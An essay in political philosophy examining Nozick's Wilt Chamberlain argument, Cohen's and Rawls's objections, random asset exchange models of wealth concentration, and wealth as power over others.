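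| Does the outcome pass? | No force or fraud | Would agree knowing the results | Knows the odds | Knows the immediate upshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing in a fair lottery | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bankruptcy of the record shop | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chamberlain's fortune, if the fans foresee it and would go anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A defender of the market needs a condition that most market outcomes meet, but most outcomes meet only the conditions that require people to know the least about them. The bottom row also raises a problem for Cohen. His strictest condition is met if each fan would buy a ticket even with perfect foresight, yet every fan might still wish that Chamberlain's fortune had never come about.

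### A million separate decisions

Suppose each of the million fans values the season's games at 60 cents and pays 25 cents to see them. Each would also pay 40 cents to live in a society where Chamberlain did not become so rich. The table shows how one fan fares, in cents, if the games go ahead whatever the fan does.

| | The other fans go | The other fans stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| This fan goes | 60 − 25 − 40 = −5 | 60 − 25 = 35 |
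| This fan stays at home | −40 | 0 |

Each fan is 35 cents better off going, whatever the others do, because one fan's absence only reduces the fortune from $250,000 to $249,999.75. So everyone goes, and everyone ends up 5 cents worse off than if they had all stayed at home. This can happen even if every fan is fully informed and has studied the table.

If the fans' dislike of the fortune rises in proportion to its size, each payment costs every fan 40 millionths of a cent. Any one fan would be foolish to give up the games to avoid that. But across a million fans the cost is 40 cents, more than the 35 cents the payer gains. Cohen is therefore too hard on people who don't care where their money goes. It is sensible for them not to care when they buy a ticket, though it would be odd when they vote on a tax.

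The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines its subject as a kind of collective action problem in which each person's incentive not to contribute threatens the efficient production of a collective good. In the Chamberlain case, the good is the absence of a great fortune, and fans contribute to it by staying away. Car pollution has a similar structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone would breathe better air if everyone paid a little extra for a cleaner car. A driver who saves money by buying the dirtier car hardly affects the air, so sales of dirtier cars don't show that drivers like smog.

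*Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005), a blog post that presents Cohen's point as a collective action problem, describes fans who would boycott the games if they were sure that enough others would join them. The fans in the table are harder to organise, because they would go to the games even if they knew everyone else was staying at home.

Cohen suggests that a convention against such payments might develop or, more simply, that citizens might adopt a "democratically authorized taxation system" to keep differences in wealth within acceptable limits. The tax has a large advantage over a boycott because the fans still see the games. If it took the whole $250,000 and Chamberlain played anyway, each fan would finish 35 cents ahead, even if the state wasted the revenue. Suppose instead that he keeps $50,000, the least he would play for in the earlier example, and that the state returns 20 cents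 to each fan. Each fan then pays a net 5 cents for games worth 60 cents, loses the equivalent of 8 cents from disliking the smaller fortune, and finishes 47 cents ahead. Cohen declines to discuss whether Chamberlain would still play, but he rejects the view that Chamberlain obviously would not.

The calculation leaves out Chamberlain, who gains $250,000 from the untaxed season while the fans together lose $50,000. A tax therefore would not benefit everyone, whereas a rule about car exhausts might. The fans have a good reason to want the tax, and their ticket purchases are no evidence that they approve of D2. But wanting the tax does not give them a right to impose it on Chamberlain. Establishing that right requires a further premise, such as Nagel's claim that all shares under D1 were liable to tax from the start.

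### Keeping to a pattern by choice

Nozick doubts that people would have the motivation, information and coordination to keep to a pattern voluntarily. He asks whether those who don't want the pattern will have to be "reeducated".

Cohen answers that socialists have traditionally expected the desire for capitalist exchange to fade as other desires grew stronger, such as a liking for cooperation and a dislike of being anyone's master or servant. He warns against taking this view of human nature on trust, but says that Nozick gives no argument against it. A socialist society also doesn't need everyone to share these desires. Freiman's *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty* notes that Cohen suggests he would not forbid private enterprise if it were rare, and might even set aside some territory for capitalists. Freiman, who defends capitalism, replies that a society's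 most productive members might all move to that territory, citing Cuban baseball players. If Chamberlain could double his pay by moving a few miles, the pattern would survive at home only because he had left.

The worries about information and coordination have much less force against a tax. They would be decisive if each citizen had to work out, before buying a ticket, how the purchase would affect everyone's relative holdings. With a tax, the fan needs to know only the price, and the tax office checks Chamberlain's receipts at the end of the year. Cohen also wants to keep inequality within limits, which takes less information than restoring an exact pattern after each game. Nozick would say that collecting the tax is the interference he predicted. It certainly interferes with Chamberlain and with anyone who voted against it, but for the fans in the table it is a way to get an outcome they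 want and cannot bring about individually.

In *Who Would Choose Socialism?* (1978), an article in the magazine *Reason*, Nozick used the kibbutz, a type of communal settlement in Israel, to estimate how many people have such wants. Kibbutzim were prosperous and respected, received tax benefits, and offered a variety of work and leisure, so he thought that most Israelis who lived elsewhere did so because they preferred to. Kibbutz members made up 3.5% of Israel's Jewish population and about 6% of its Ashkenazi Jews, the group from which 85% of members came. Nozick concluded that about 6% of people would choose socialism under very favourable conditions, though he allowed that the estimate needed refining, since some people stayed away only because their partners objected.

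This counts against the hope that most people would come to prefer a fully communal life. It is much weaker evidence about the fans, because moving to a kibbutz changes a person's home, work and daily company, while voting for a tax on very high incomes changes hardly any of these. A person could easily refuse to join a kibbutz and still vote for the tax.

Sanchez (2007), in *Kibbutz Kibitz*, quotes a *Guardian* report that the oldest kibbutz in Israel, with 320 members, had decided to change how it paid its members. They had put their salaries into a common account and received free services and an allowance according to need. Under the new system, they would earn different salaries according to ability and keep them. Sanchez takes this to support Nozick, and it does suggest that even people who have chosen equality may tire of it. But the members gave up their pattern by deciding together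 how to share income, and Nozick's fans have no chance to make that kind of decision.

### Contracts instead of taxes

A libertarian can accept that the fans have a collective action problem and still deny that they need the state to solve it. In discussing a similar problem about charity, Nozick imagines rich people who all support a compulsory scheme under which each sends money to one poor person, and asks why they would stop giving if the compulsion ended. If all of them are willing to give provided that the others do, he says, they can sign a contract to give on that condition. He holds that no one may compel those who refuse to sign, because they are entitled to their holdings, and that the others should be persuaded to ignore them.

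The fans could sign a contract to stay at home if enough others do the same. On the figures above, boycotters end up better off than in the untaxed season only if more than 875,000 fans take part, since otherwise the remaining fans make Chamberlain rich enough to cost each boycotter 5 cents or more. So the boycotters could follow Nozick's advice and ignore refusers if there were fewer than 125,000 of them. Better still, the fans could agree to bargain with Chamberlain as a group and pay him no more than 5 cents each. If he accepted, they would get the same 47 cents as under the tax, and Nozick would have no grounds to object.

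In practice, such a contract would be very hard to arrange. Each fan would gain only 52 cents from it, so a fan who had to spend an evening reading it would probably not bother. Nozick's charity example also makes cooperation unusually easy, as he points out. Each donor helps a particular person whether or not the others give, whereas a fan who stays at home achieves nothing unless others do too. Nozick also considers evils whose parts make each other worse, so that treating one part has little effect unless people treat the rest at the same time. In such cases, he advises reformers to organise a coordinated start to voluntary giving. That is reasonable advice for a few hundred rich donors, but a million people with a few cents each at stake would find it hard to follow.

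Nozick also points out that people who all prefer compulsion to a voluntary scheme may disagree about which compulsory scheme to have. A fan who would give up 40 cents to prevent Chamberlain's fortune and a fan who would give up only 10 will want different tax rates. Democratic societies settle such questions by majority vote, which also binds people who did not agree to any compulsory scheme.

### The fan who would rather have the game

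Nozick denies that people have a right to a say in every decision that greatly affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her choice changes all their lives, but nobody thinks all five should vote on whom she marries. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini considered retiring, his orchestra's musicians stood to lose good jobs, but they had no right to vote on his retirement. A follower of Nozick will say that the last fan is likewise entitled to decide how to use her quarter, even if the other 999,999 wish she would keep it at home.

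These examples persuade because everyone already agrees whose decision it is. A woman whose suitors voted on her marriage would lose control of something central to her life. Under the tax, the last fan still decides whether to go, and she loses something only if she wants Chamberlain to be rich. In that case she and the other fans want incompatible things, and the tax determines who gets their way. Nozick would settle the conflict by asking who has the right to decide rather than by counting preferences. But whether her rights include making Chamberlain rich free of tax depends on the terms of D1, so the marriage example cannot settle the question.

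Freiman's main argument suggests another way to respect both sides. Under capitalism, he says, people who want to share can do so. Ten bakers may pool their ovens and flour, and the state has no grounds to stop them. Under socialism, if a baker tries to leave a cooperative with a tenth of its equipment, the others will forcibly stop him. Fans who love equality could also form an association under capitalism, tax one another, and leave everyone else alone.

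This is a good answer for bakers who want to work as equals, but it does not give the fans what they want. Their 40 cents was for living in a society without such a fortune, and a voluntary association does nothing to prevent the fortune outside it. Chamberlain has no reason to join, since he would lose the most by doing so. Similarly, people who dislike smog would still have to breathe it if they formed a club whose members drove clean cars while the rest of the city drove dirty ones.

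### Ordinary consent

The most natural libertarian reply is that consent never requires people to foresee all the effects of what they do. People marry, change jobs and have children without such foresight, and their choices are still their own. Supporters of a tax can't foresee all its effects either, so if a lack of foresight invalidated the fans' agreement, it would also invalidate the supporters' votes. Jankovic and Block stipulate that the exchange involved no force or fraud, that everyone knew exactly what they were getting, and that both sides gained even in hindsight.

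Egalitarians should accept all of this as an account of when a sale is valid. The fans cannot ask for their quarters back, and Cohen does not need to claim otherwise. Each fan does gain in hindsight, ending up 35 cents better off than if that fan alone had stayed at home. But the million exchanges together leave each fan 5 cents worse off.

A fan can validly consent to pay Chamberlain without approving of everything that follows from the payment. Nozick's theory officially needs only the valid payment, because it counts Chamberlain's holdings as just if he got the money through just transfers. But Nozick also describes people as voluntarily moving to D2, which makes D2 sound like something they chose, and this is a large part of why an egalitarian reader hesitates to call it unjust. A libertarian can drop this suggestion and keep the argument, but the case that D2 is just then depends on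 the preservation principle alone.

Jankovic and Block also argue that if D2 is unjust, the fans who helped produce it by paying Chamberlain are guilty too, and any remedy should apply to both sides of the exchange. This would be a good reply to someone who saw the tax as a punishment. On the view Cohen and Nagel suggest, nobody has done anything wrong, and the state taxes Chamberlain because he is the one who has the money.

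### Fans who know and accept

Suppose every fan knows how rich Chamberlain will become and pays anyway. Their reasons for paying determine whether this defeats Cohen's objection. Some fans may not mind his fortune, or may be pleased for him. If all the fans feel this way, they fully agree to D2, and the objection from consent fails.

Other fans may mind the fortune but think the games are worth it. Suppose a fan values the season at 70 cents, pays 25 cents for it, and minds the fortune as much as losing 40 cents. That fan gains 5 cents overall. On these figures, anyone who values the games at more than 65 cents would rather have the season with the fortune than have neither. Such fans accept D2 in a sense, but they would do better if the state taxed the fortune away and the games went ahead. The fan in this example would then gain 45 cents. Buying a ticket doesn't show that fans prefer D2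 to this alternative, because the ticket office doesn't offer it.

The fans in the original example value the games at 60 cents. They know Chamberlain will make a fortune and would rather have no games and no fortune than both, but they pay because staying away alone would change nothing. Since they buy tickets just as Chamberlain's admirers do, attendance figures can't show how many fans accept the inequality. A vote on the tax would give some indication.

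Cohen's objection thus depends on what the fans want. It works against Nozick's claim that the payments by themselves show D2 to be just, because people who regret D2 could have made the same payments. It does not apply to a society whose members have all considered the fortune and are content with it. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* reaches this limit by supposing that the fans care more about basketball than about equality. It then asks instead how the fortune affects people outside the exchange.

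## Whether just steps always lead to just outcomes

Readers seldom question the preservation principle at first, because it is hard to see how an injustice could arise from a just situation if nobody does anything wrong. Cohen argues that the principle seems self-evident only when readers confuse two meanings of "just step".

A "just step" may mean one that never turns a just situation into an unjust one, or one in which nobody acts unjustly. If Nozick means steps that never make a just situation unjust, his principle that just steps from a just situation lead to a just outcome is true but trivial, and an egalitarian can accept it while denying that the payments to Chamberlain were just steps in this sense. If he means steps in which nobody acts unjustly, the principle has real content and would help him a good deal, since almost everyone agrees that Chamberlain and the fans behave well,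 but it may be false.

The claim that a safe path never leads to a dangerous place has the same ambiguity. A path can be safe to walk along and still end at a cliff edge, so in that sense the claim is false. It is true if a safe path is defined as one that leads nowhere dangerous, but then it doesn't help a walker work out where a particular path goes.

Nozick's comparison with logic makes the ambiguity easy to miss. Logicians describe rules of inference by the form of the sentences, without mentioning truth, and then prove that the rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Similarly, a defender of Nozick would have to describe just transfers without saying that they preserve justice, for instance as voluntary exchanges without fraud, and then give a reason to think they do. Nozick gives a rough description of just transfers but no reason to think that they preserve justice.

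Under Nozick's theory, whether a distribution is just depends only on how it came about. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice*, calls such a theory purely procedural. Someone who holds such a theory cannot conclude from the result alone that something went wrong. One clear case in which people act justly and still reach an unjust result would therefore show that the theory needs changing, though not how much.

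### The rolling pin and the diamond

Cohen imagines a rolling pin that rolls out of its owner's kitchen and downhill into the kitchen of a neighbour, who mistakes it for one he lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the neighbour now holds a pin he is not entitled to, because it still belongs to its first owner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Cohen has misread Nozick. Nozick's just steps must be free of injustice and also pass ownership from one person to another. Most people would say that ownership passes only when both parties know about the transfer and want it, so the runaway pin does not change owners. Vallentyne takes justice in Nozick's theory to mean that nobody infringes an enforceable right, and a person infringes a right by crossing the boundary it protects without suitable authorization. On this reading, the neighbour commits an injustice whenever he bakes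 with the pin, even if he does so innocently.

So a small amendment deals with the accident without weakening Nozick's argument in the Chamberlain case, because the fans pay their quarters on purpose. But the amendment makes it matter more that he never spelled out his principle of transfer.

A mistaken sale is harder to dismiss, because both parties do intend the transfer. Suppose a woman sells a stone for $5 when she and the buyer both believe it is glass, and a jeweller later tells the buyer it is a diamond worth $5,000. There was no force or fraud, but Cohen still thinks justice is not fully served if the buyer keeps the stone over her protest. People disagree about this case more than about the pin. In *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a jeweller keep an uncut diamond he had bought for a dollar when neither side knew what it was.

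Anyone who shares Cohen's reaction can require that the parties know what they are exchanging. This is the least demanding condition on foresight that would exclude the sale, and Chamberlain's contract easily meets it. But it is hard to say how far the condition reaches. If a farmer sells land without knowing that there is oil beneath it, the oil was there at the time of the sale, just as the stone was already a diamond. Yet cancelling every sale in which the seller was ignorant of something valuable would disrupt much ordinary business and remove most of the reward for finding what others have overlooked. A libertarian can limit the condition to mistakes about what kind of thing is for sale. That rule is workable, but its supporters would probably defend it as convenient, and Nozick does not usually accept that kind of reason.

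### The failed insurer

In other cases everyone intends the transfer and knows what is being exchanged. Suppose that 1,000 households each pay $100 a year to insure houses worth $50,000 each. One house burns down in an average year, so the company expects claims of $50,000 and collects $100,000 in premiums. Then five houses burn down in one dry summer. The company divides its $100,000 among the five families and closes. Each family receives $20,000 and loses $30,000, although it paid its premiums and took every reasonable precaution, and the company deceived no one.

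One possible amendment is to count the unpaid claims as an injustice that someone has to put right. Vallentyne uses a similar idea to answer an objection he attributes to Davis. If a thief steals something and destroys it, everyone may still be entitled to whatever they have left, so Nozick's definition seems to count the new distribution as just. Vallentyne replies that the thief owes compensation, so he is holding property to which he is not entitled. This reply works if the thief has money, but the insurer has none. The people who do have money acquired it properly, so the amendment gives the five families a claim that the insurer cannot pay.

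A larger amendment would make the other 995 households cover the loss, at about $151 each. But this would redistribute money from people who have wronged nobody to people who have been unlucky, and Nozick denies that justice requires that. He would do better to leave the principle alone and say that the families have suffered a misfortune but no injustice, since they bought a promise from a company that could fail and did.

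This answer is consistent, and many people would accept it in the case of the five houses. It is harder to accept if the families lose everything and their neighbours could easily help. Someone who thinks that injustice requires a wrongdoer can therefore keep the preservation principle, but must believe that destitution is never unjust unless somebody wronged the destitute. Egalitarians reject that belief, and minor rewording would not resolve the disagreement.

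### The coin toss for slavery

The hardest of Cohen's cases for Nozick to answer involves two people who would each very much like to own a slave and are willing to risk becoming one. They toss a coin, and the winner enslaves the loser. They began as equals and ran the same risk with full knowledge of the odds. If the preservation principle holds for steps free of injustice, the resulting slavery is just.

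Nozick would not have needed an amendment, since he wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that he believed a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. But if the loser, who has long regretted the bet, tries to leave ten years later and the police bring him back, a defender of the principle has to say that the police are enforcing justice. The loser may have been a fool to toss the coin, and he may have no right to complain that the winner tricked him, but something may still be wrong with his condition.

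Some libertarians reject voluntary slavery without giving up the principle. Murray Rothbard argued that people cannot hand over control of their own wills, so a contract of slavery transfers nothing. On this view, no title passes in the coin toss, just as none passes in the rolling pin case. People can part with money completely, though, so the payments to Chamberlain still transfer title.

This is a good reply, and perhaps the best one available, but it implies that people can own something, in this case themselves, without having the power to transfer it in full. A libertarian who says this can no longer argue that full power of transfer is part of what ownership means. The claim that the fans could pass on an unlimited, tax-free title to their quarters then needs further support, as Nagel said it did.

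Other opponents of slavery contracts would forbid them because of their outcome. These opponents use the result to decide which steps are acceptable, so an egalitarian can ask why great inequality of wealth should not count as a bad result too. The libertarian may reply, correctly, that slavery is far worse, but then the disagreement is about how bad an outcome must be to justify forbidding the steps that lead to it. Nozick himself restricts transfers because of their outcome when he denies that anyone may buy up all the drinking water.

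A defender of the market might also use the coin toss to argue that business is a gamble, and that people who accept a gamble have to accept its results. Cohen replies that a person can decline a lottery ticket and keep the money, but hardly anyone can decline to take part in a market. Someone without land or savings has to sell their labour, and even a person who lives on savings is exposed to changes in prices. Holding people to a gamble they had to take to make a living is therefore different from holding them to one they could have refused.

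Libertarians can answer that a worker who must take some job is still free to refuse any particular one, and that nobody wrongs the worker by making an offer. Cohen's contrast is also of little use against the Chamberlain story as Nozick tells it, because the fans can stay home and keep their quarters. It becomes relevant after decades of many such exchanges, when some people enter the market with nothing to sell but their work.

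### Rawls on background conditions

Rawls made the passage of time central to his reply to Nozick. In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, Rawls (1978) used Nozick's book for his account of libertarianism. He defines the basic structure as the way a society's main institutions fit together and divide the advantages of cooperation. It includes the political constitution, the legal forms of property, the family and the organisation of the economy. He argues that justice applies to this structure first and that its principles need not be the same as those for individual conduct.

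His argument about transactions begins with a society in which people make agreements under fair conditions, and each agreement is fair by itself. Over the years, even if no one cheats, the results of many agreements combine with inheritance, luck and social change until some people have much better opportunities than others. The conditions that made the early agreements fair have then disappeared, possibly without anyone noticing.

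Suppose a town has twenty employers, and over thirty years nineteen of them retire and sell their firms to the twentieth at a good price. Each sale is as innocent as buying a ticket to watch Chamberlain play. But a worker who dislikes the wage on offer then has to leave town to find another employer. The employment contract may have the same wording as before, but the worker now signs it from a much weaker position.

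It would be hard to prevent this with stricter rules for individuals. A retiring owner would have to estimate how the sale would combine with eighteen others, some of them decades away, and nobody could follow a rule like that. Rawls therefore proposes a division of labour. Individuals follow simple rules, such as those against force and fraud, and are otherwise free to do as they please. Institutions such as taxes on income and inheritance correct the gradual drift that the simple rules allow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes a fair distribution of advantages, in his theory, as a background matter for constitutional and legal provisions. Individuals don't have to consult his principle favouring the worst off before buying a ticket, since Rawls says in a note to *The Basic Structure as Subject* that he never meant it as a basis for all morality.

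Like Nozick, Rawls thinks that people can settle what is just by following a fair procedure, without comparing the outcome with an ideal set of shares. But as Vallentyne points out in a note, they mean different things by a purely procedural theory. Nozick's theory requires a just starting point as well as just steps. Rawls's theory counts whatever results from a certain procedure as just, without presupposing that the earlier situation was just. For income and wealth, that procedure includes the institutions that keep conditions fair. Rawls could therefore accept an amended preservation principle, on which whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is just so long as fair background conditions last. This is a large amendment because it makes taxes part of the process that confers title.

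Nozick's defenders reply that background institutions need their own justification. Calling a tax part of the background does not show that anyone has the right to levy it. On this view, Rawls has described a process that some people may dislike, but he still has to explain why its results entitle the state to interfere.

The demand is reasonable, but it applies to both sides. The rules courts use to recognise titles, enforce contracts and transfer inheritances are background institutions too. Nozick would justify them by appealing to rights that exist prior to law, which his opponents dispute. The preservation principle cannot settle that dispute because it presupposes an account of which steps are just.

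Rawls also denied that his system would require the interference Nozick feared, in which officials continually correct the distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, justice gives Chamberlain a claim to whatever income he receives over his life under a properly designed set of institutions, but not to his exact holdings on the day before or after a game. A 70% tax on his $250,000 would leave him with $75,000 and violate no claim of his, provided that he could foresee the tax.

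The encyclopedia gives a rejoinder on Nozick's behalf. People's needs, tastes and abilities change unpredictably, so a government that always tries to do the best it can for the worst off will have to keep changing the rules. Rawls admits that even a well-ordered society always needs adjustments. Some of these will break promises made under the earlier rules. Suppose Chamberlain signs a three-year contract when the tax is 50%, and the rate rises to 70% after the first season. He loses $50,000 a year that he had been told he would keep.

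A legislature could reduce the harm to Chamberlain by announcing tax changes early or exempting existing contracts, but it could not compensate him for years of practice he undertook with the old rate in mind. The rejoinder shows that holdings under Rawls's scheme are less secure than his talk of foreseeable taxes suggests, but it does not show that the changes are unjust. If the public rules allow rates on future earnings to rise, Chamberlain was entitled to the current rate only until the legislature changed it.

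### Fair bets and growing inequality

Rawls's argument depends partly on the factual claim that individually fair transactions tend to produce large inequalities if nothing corrects them. He first explained pure procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice*, using the example of a series of fair bets, after which any resulting distribution of cash is fair. Physicists and economists have since worked out what happens when a whole population makes fair bets for a long time.

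Greenberg and Gao (2023) review this research in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*. In most of the models, a computer repeatedly picks two agents from a large population and moves some wealth from one to the other, keeping the total fixed. The idea comes from physics, where gas molecules exchange energy when they collide. The sociologist John Angle published a very similar model in 1986, more than a decade before the physicists began, but they did not know of his work.

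In the yard-sale model, two agents toss a fair coin for a stake equal to a fraction *f* of the poorer one's wealth. The toss can represent a sale in which the price is equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low. On average, neither agent gains or loses. If both start with $100 and *f* is 0.2, they have $120 and $80 after the first toss. The next stake is 20% of $80, or $16. If the poorer agent wins it, that agent has $96 and the other has $104, so the agent who lost first and then won is still $4 below their starting wealth.

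The effect is easiest to calculate when one agent is much richer than the other. The stake is then always a fraction *f* of the poorer agent's wealth, which each toss multiplies by either 1 + *f* or 1 − *f*. The average of these is 1, so the average wealth of agents in this position does not change. But the gains and losses multiply instead of adding up, and the way to follow repeated multiplication is to use logarithms. The expected change in the logarithm of the poorer agent's wealth is

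½ ln(1 + *f*) + ½ ln(1 − *f*) = ½ ln(1 − *f*²),

which is negative for any stake above zero. With *f* = 0.2 it is about −0.0204 per trade. After 100 trades it comes to −2.04, so the agent's typical wealth has fallen to about 13% of what it was. The same figure comes from supposing that the agent wins exactly half the time, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and 0.96 multiplied by itself 50 times is 0.13.

| Wins in 100 trades | What becomes of $100 |
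|---|---|
| 40 | $0.23 |
| 45 | $1.71 |
| 50 | $12.99 |
| 55 | $98.63 |
| 60 | $749 |

An agent has to win at least 56 times to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. The average stays at $100 because the gains of a few very lucky agents offset everyone else's losses. The rich partner faces the same odds, but if they have a hundred times as much as the agent, the stake is just 0.2% of their wealth, and only an extraordinary run of bad luck would do any damage.

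In *Wealth concentration in systems with unbiased binary exchanges*, Cardoso, Gonçalves and Iglesias (2020) proved that the outcome does not depend on the details of the yard-sale rule. Their theorem covers any exchange between pairs of agents in which both have an expected gain of zero, total wealth is fixed and nobody can go into debt. They measure inequality by the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when a single agent has everything.

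The proof has three parts. First, an agent with nothing stays at nothing, because someone who cannot lose can have an expected gain of zero only by never winning. Second, the Gini index never falls, because it is based on the gaps in wealth between pairs of people, and a fair bet cannot reduce the expected gap between the person betting and anybody else. If someone with $100 bets $20, for example, the gap with a person who has $90 is $10 before the bet and either $30 or $10 after it, which averages $20. Third, since the index cannot rise above 1, it must settle, and it can settle only when nobody who still has wealth is trading. In the limit of an infinitely large population, a vanishingly small fraction of people ends up with all the wealth, and exchange stops.

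An obvious remedy is to limit how much people may risk. Giordano, Cortés and colleagues (2025), in *Limiting risk to reduce inequality*, tested this in simulations of 1,000 agents, each with its own stake drawn at random between zero and a maximum. When the coin was fair, the Gini index still approached 1 under a lower maximum, only more slowly, because small losses compound. According to the formula, with stakes of 1%, a typical agent facing a much richer partner still has 99.5% of its wealth after 100 trades, but only 13% after about 41,000.

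The limit did reduce the final inequality once the odds also favoured the poorer agent. Giordano and colleagues represent help from the state with a "social protection factor". When the factor is 0.1, an agent with $100 has a 55% chance of beating one with $300, and the chance approaches 60% against a vastly richer partner. At 60%, an agent who stakes a fifth of its wealth typically grows about 2% richer with each trade, whereas one who stakes half grows about 3% poorer, so a limit on risk becomes useful when the odds are good. In these models, then, a limit on individual bets cannot hold inequality down without something that systematically favours the poor, such as a tax. This fits Rawls's division of labour rather well, although nobody designed the models to test it.

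### What the models leave out

A voluntary sale of basketball tickets differs from a coin toss because both sides normally expect to gain. In the yard-sale model, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so a fan who bought a ticket would appear 25 cents poorer, with no value recorded for seeing the game. The standard models also leave out production. They hold total wealth fixed, whereas in a real economy a person can become rich by making something new, and others may become richer at the same time.

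The agents do not choose their trades either, since the computer selects their partners and they cannot refuse. Cardoso and colleagues report an objection that the economist Thomas Lux made to an earlier rule, under which each agent risked a fraction of its own wealth on a 50-50 bet. An agent with $1,000 who met one with $100 would risk $200 to win $20, and Lux asked why any rational person would agree to that. A similar question arises about the poor in the yard-sale model. Each bet has an expected gain of zero, but a person who kept betting would very probably be ruined, and most people would stop after a few losses. The model is more realistic for risks that people cannot avoid, such as a bad harvest or a factory closure. It therefore applies best to the markets that Cohen had in mind, where people have to take part to live.

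The results also depend on the choice of rule. Greenberg and Gao describe a family of models in which exchange looks the same when run backwards. In a simple example, each trade moves one dollar and is cancelled if the loser has no money. Wealth then settles into a stable distribution instead of collecting in one place, because an agent with nothing can still win a dollar. Wagner (2025), in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, gives the Gini index of that distribution as 0.5, lower than the figures for wealth in real economies. He writes that researchers have so far chosen the rules somewhat arbitrarily and that the models lack robust empirical support. Greenberg and Gao mention extensions that add growth, goods, networks and strategic behaviour, and argue that the field needs to represent the economy's structure more explicitly before it can explain much.

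Cardoso and colleagues claim more about the real world than their theorem supports. They note that the richest 1% of Americans increased their share of national wealth from 22% in 1980 to 37% in 2015, and they conclude that the apparent fairness of unregulated exchange is the cause of growing inequality. But Americans also exchanged things before 1980, so exchange alone cannot explain why the share rose in those particular years, and the theorem contains no information about taxes, wages or technology.

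The mathematics shows that extreme inequality can arise among people who start equal, have equal abilities and treat each other fairly at every step. This would not have troubled Nozick, since by the preservation principle the last agent with any money is entitled to all of it. An egalitarian who calls that result unjust needs a further premise about what is wrong with it, such as the loss of fair conditions that Rawls describes, and no theorem about coin tosses can provide one. But the yard-sale model also removes an argument for D2. People who find great fortunes acceptable often assume that, where nobody cheats, the rich must have worked harder or chosen better than the poor. In the model, nobody works or chooses anything, and one agent still ends up with nearly everything.

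## Wealth as power over other people

Wealth lets people enjoy things, and it also lets them get others to do what they want. Cohen bases an objection to great fortunes on the second use. In a passage that *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* quotes, he argues that a society may limit how much anyone holds, "regardless of how he came to hold it", to prevent that person from gaining too much power over others. This gives egalitarians a reason to object to the fortune of the last agent in the yard-sale model, who ends up with everything without cheating anyone. An innocent history is not a complete defence of a fortune, because a man who controls the only jobs in a valley has the same control whether he built the firm, inherited it or won it at cards.

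The Chamberlain story makes this power hard to see because it covers only the first season. D2 may seem harmless, since a basketball player with $250,000 will perhaps buy a large house, and nobody has much to fear from him. But the preservation principle has to cover every just transfer, including those that enrich other stars, firms, landlords and their heirs. If Chamberlain's family invested the $250,000 at 5% a year above inflation and spent none of it, they would have about $2.9 million after 50 years and $33 million after 100. Nozick's principle would entitle them to the $33 million as fully as to the original $250,000.

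According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of its wealth, and the poorest half own 2%. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half. This small group's share of the world's wealth rose from almost 4% in 1995 to over 6% in 2025.

These figures measure what people own, and owning a great deal does not always bring power. A billionaire whose money is all in paintings, for example, has little control over other people. Wealth becomes power when its owner hires people, controls something scarce that others need, funds politics, or owns the media where people get their news. Critics of such power may object to inequality, meaning that the rich have more influence than everyone else, or to domination, meaning that someone can interfere in other people's lives at will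 without having to answer to them. The difference matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

### Employers and owners of scarce things

An employer decides what employees do at work and whether they keep their jobs. The natural complaint about this power is domination, which is more serious when the employees have fewer alternatives. This is a separate issue from whether a worker who must take a job or starve takes it freely. A millionaire who owns the only mill in a valley has more power over the people there than a billionaire who owns one of twenty firms in a city, so the gap in wealth is a poor measure of this power. Taking money from the mill owner would help his workers little if he kept the mill, but a second mill, or savings they could live on while they looked for other work, would help them a good deal.

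Owners of things that other people need have a similar power, and Nozick accepts a limit on it in an extreme case. If every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, its owner has done nothing wrong, but he may not charge whatever he likes for the water. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* concludes from this example that the state may interfere in voluntary exchanges to prevent accumulations of wealth that risk making many people subservient to a few. This conclusion goes well beyond the example, because most wealthy people do not own the only remaining supply of something others need.

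In less extreme cases Nozick sides with the owner. In chapter 8 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines someone who lends a bus to a group for a year. They come to depend on it, and when the owner returns they claim a say in what happens to it because the decision affects them so much. Nozick rejects the claim, and most readers will agree, since the borrowers knew the terms and can presumably find another bus. He adds in a note that people who move to a private town, founded on justly acquired land, have no right to a say in running it unless the owner's rules give them one.

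The town is like the bus as long as residents can move elsewhere. If nearby towns accept newcomers, the founder has to govern tolerably or lose his residents. But if a few owners have bought all the towns, the residents live under rulers they can neither remove nor escape. They would still object to being dominated even if every owner were kind.

Factory owners can also put pressure on governments. Robeyns (2023), in *Having Too Much*, draws on an example from the philosopher Thomas Christiano in which citizens vote to cut greenhouse-gas emissions and a firm then threatens to move its polluting production abroad. The firm's owners can block the decision without bribing or persuading anybody. This power depends less on individual fortunes than one might expect, since the managers of a company with 100,000 small shareholders can make the same threat.

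### Money in elections

Political spending mainly raises a complaint about inequality. In 2021 Steven Schuurman, a wealthy Dutch entrepreneur, gave €1.25 million to Germany's Green Party because he was worried about the climate. Bengtson and Timmer (2026) conclude in *Politics and Foreign Donations* that whatever is wrong with large foreign donations is equally wrong with large domestic ones. Schuurman had far more opportunity to affect the election than a German nurse with one vote, but he had no German citizen at his mercy. The complaint becomes one about domination only if donors can get the laws they want whatever other people think.

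Robeyns explains why the rich are much more likely to spend money in this way. A poor person who gives $100 to a candidate goes without something they need, while a rich person gives up nothing that affects how well their life goes. Politicians who receive large gifts tend to feel indebted to the donors. Donors also influence who can stand for office, because candidates who cannot raise money rarely get far in a campaign.

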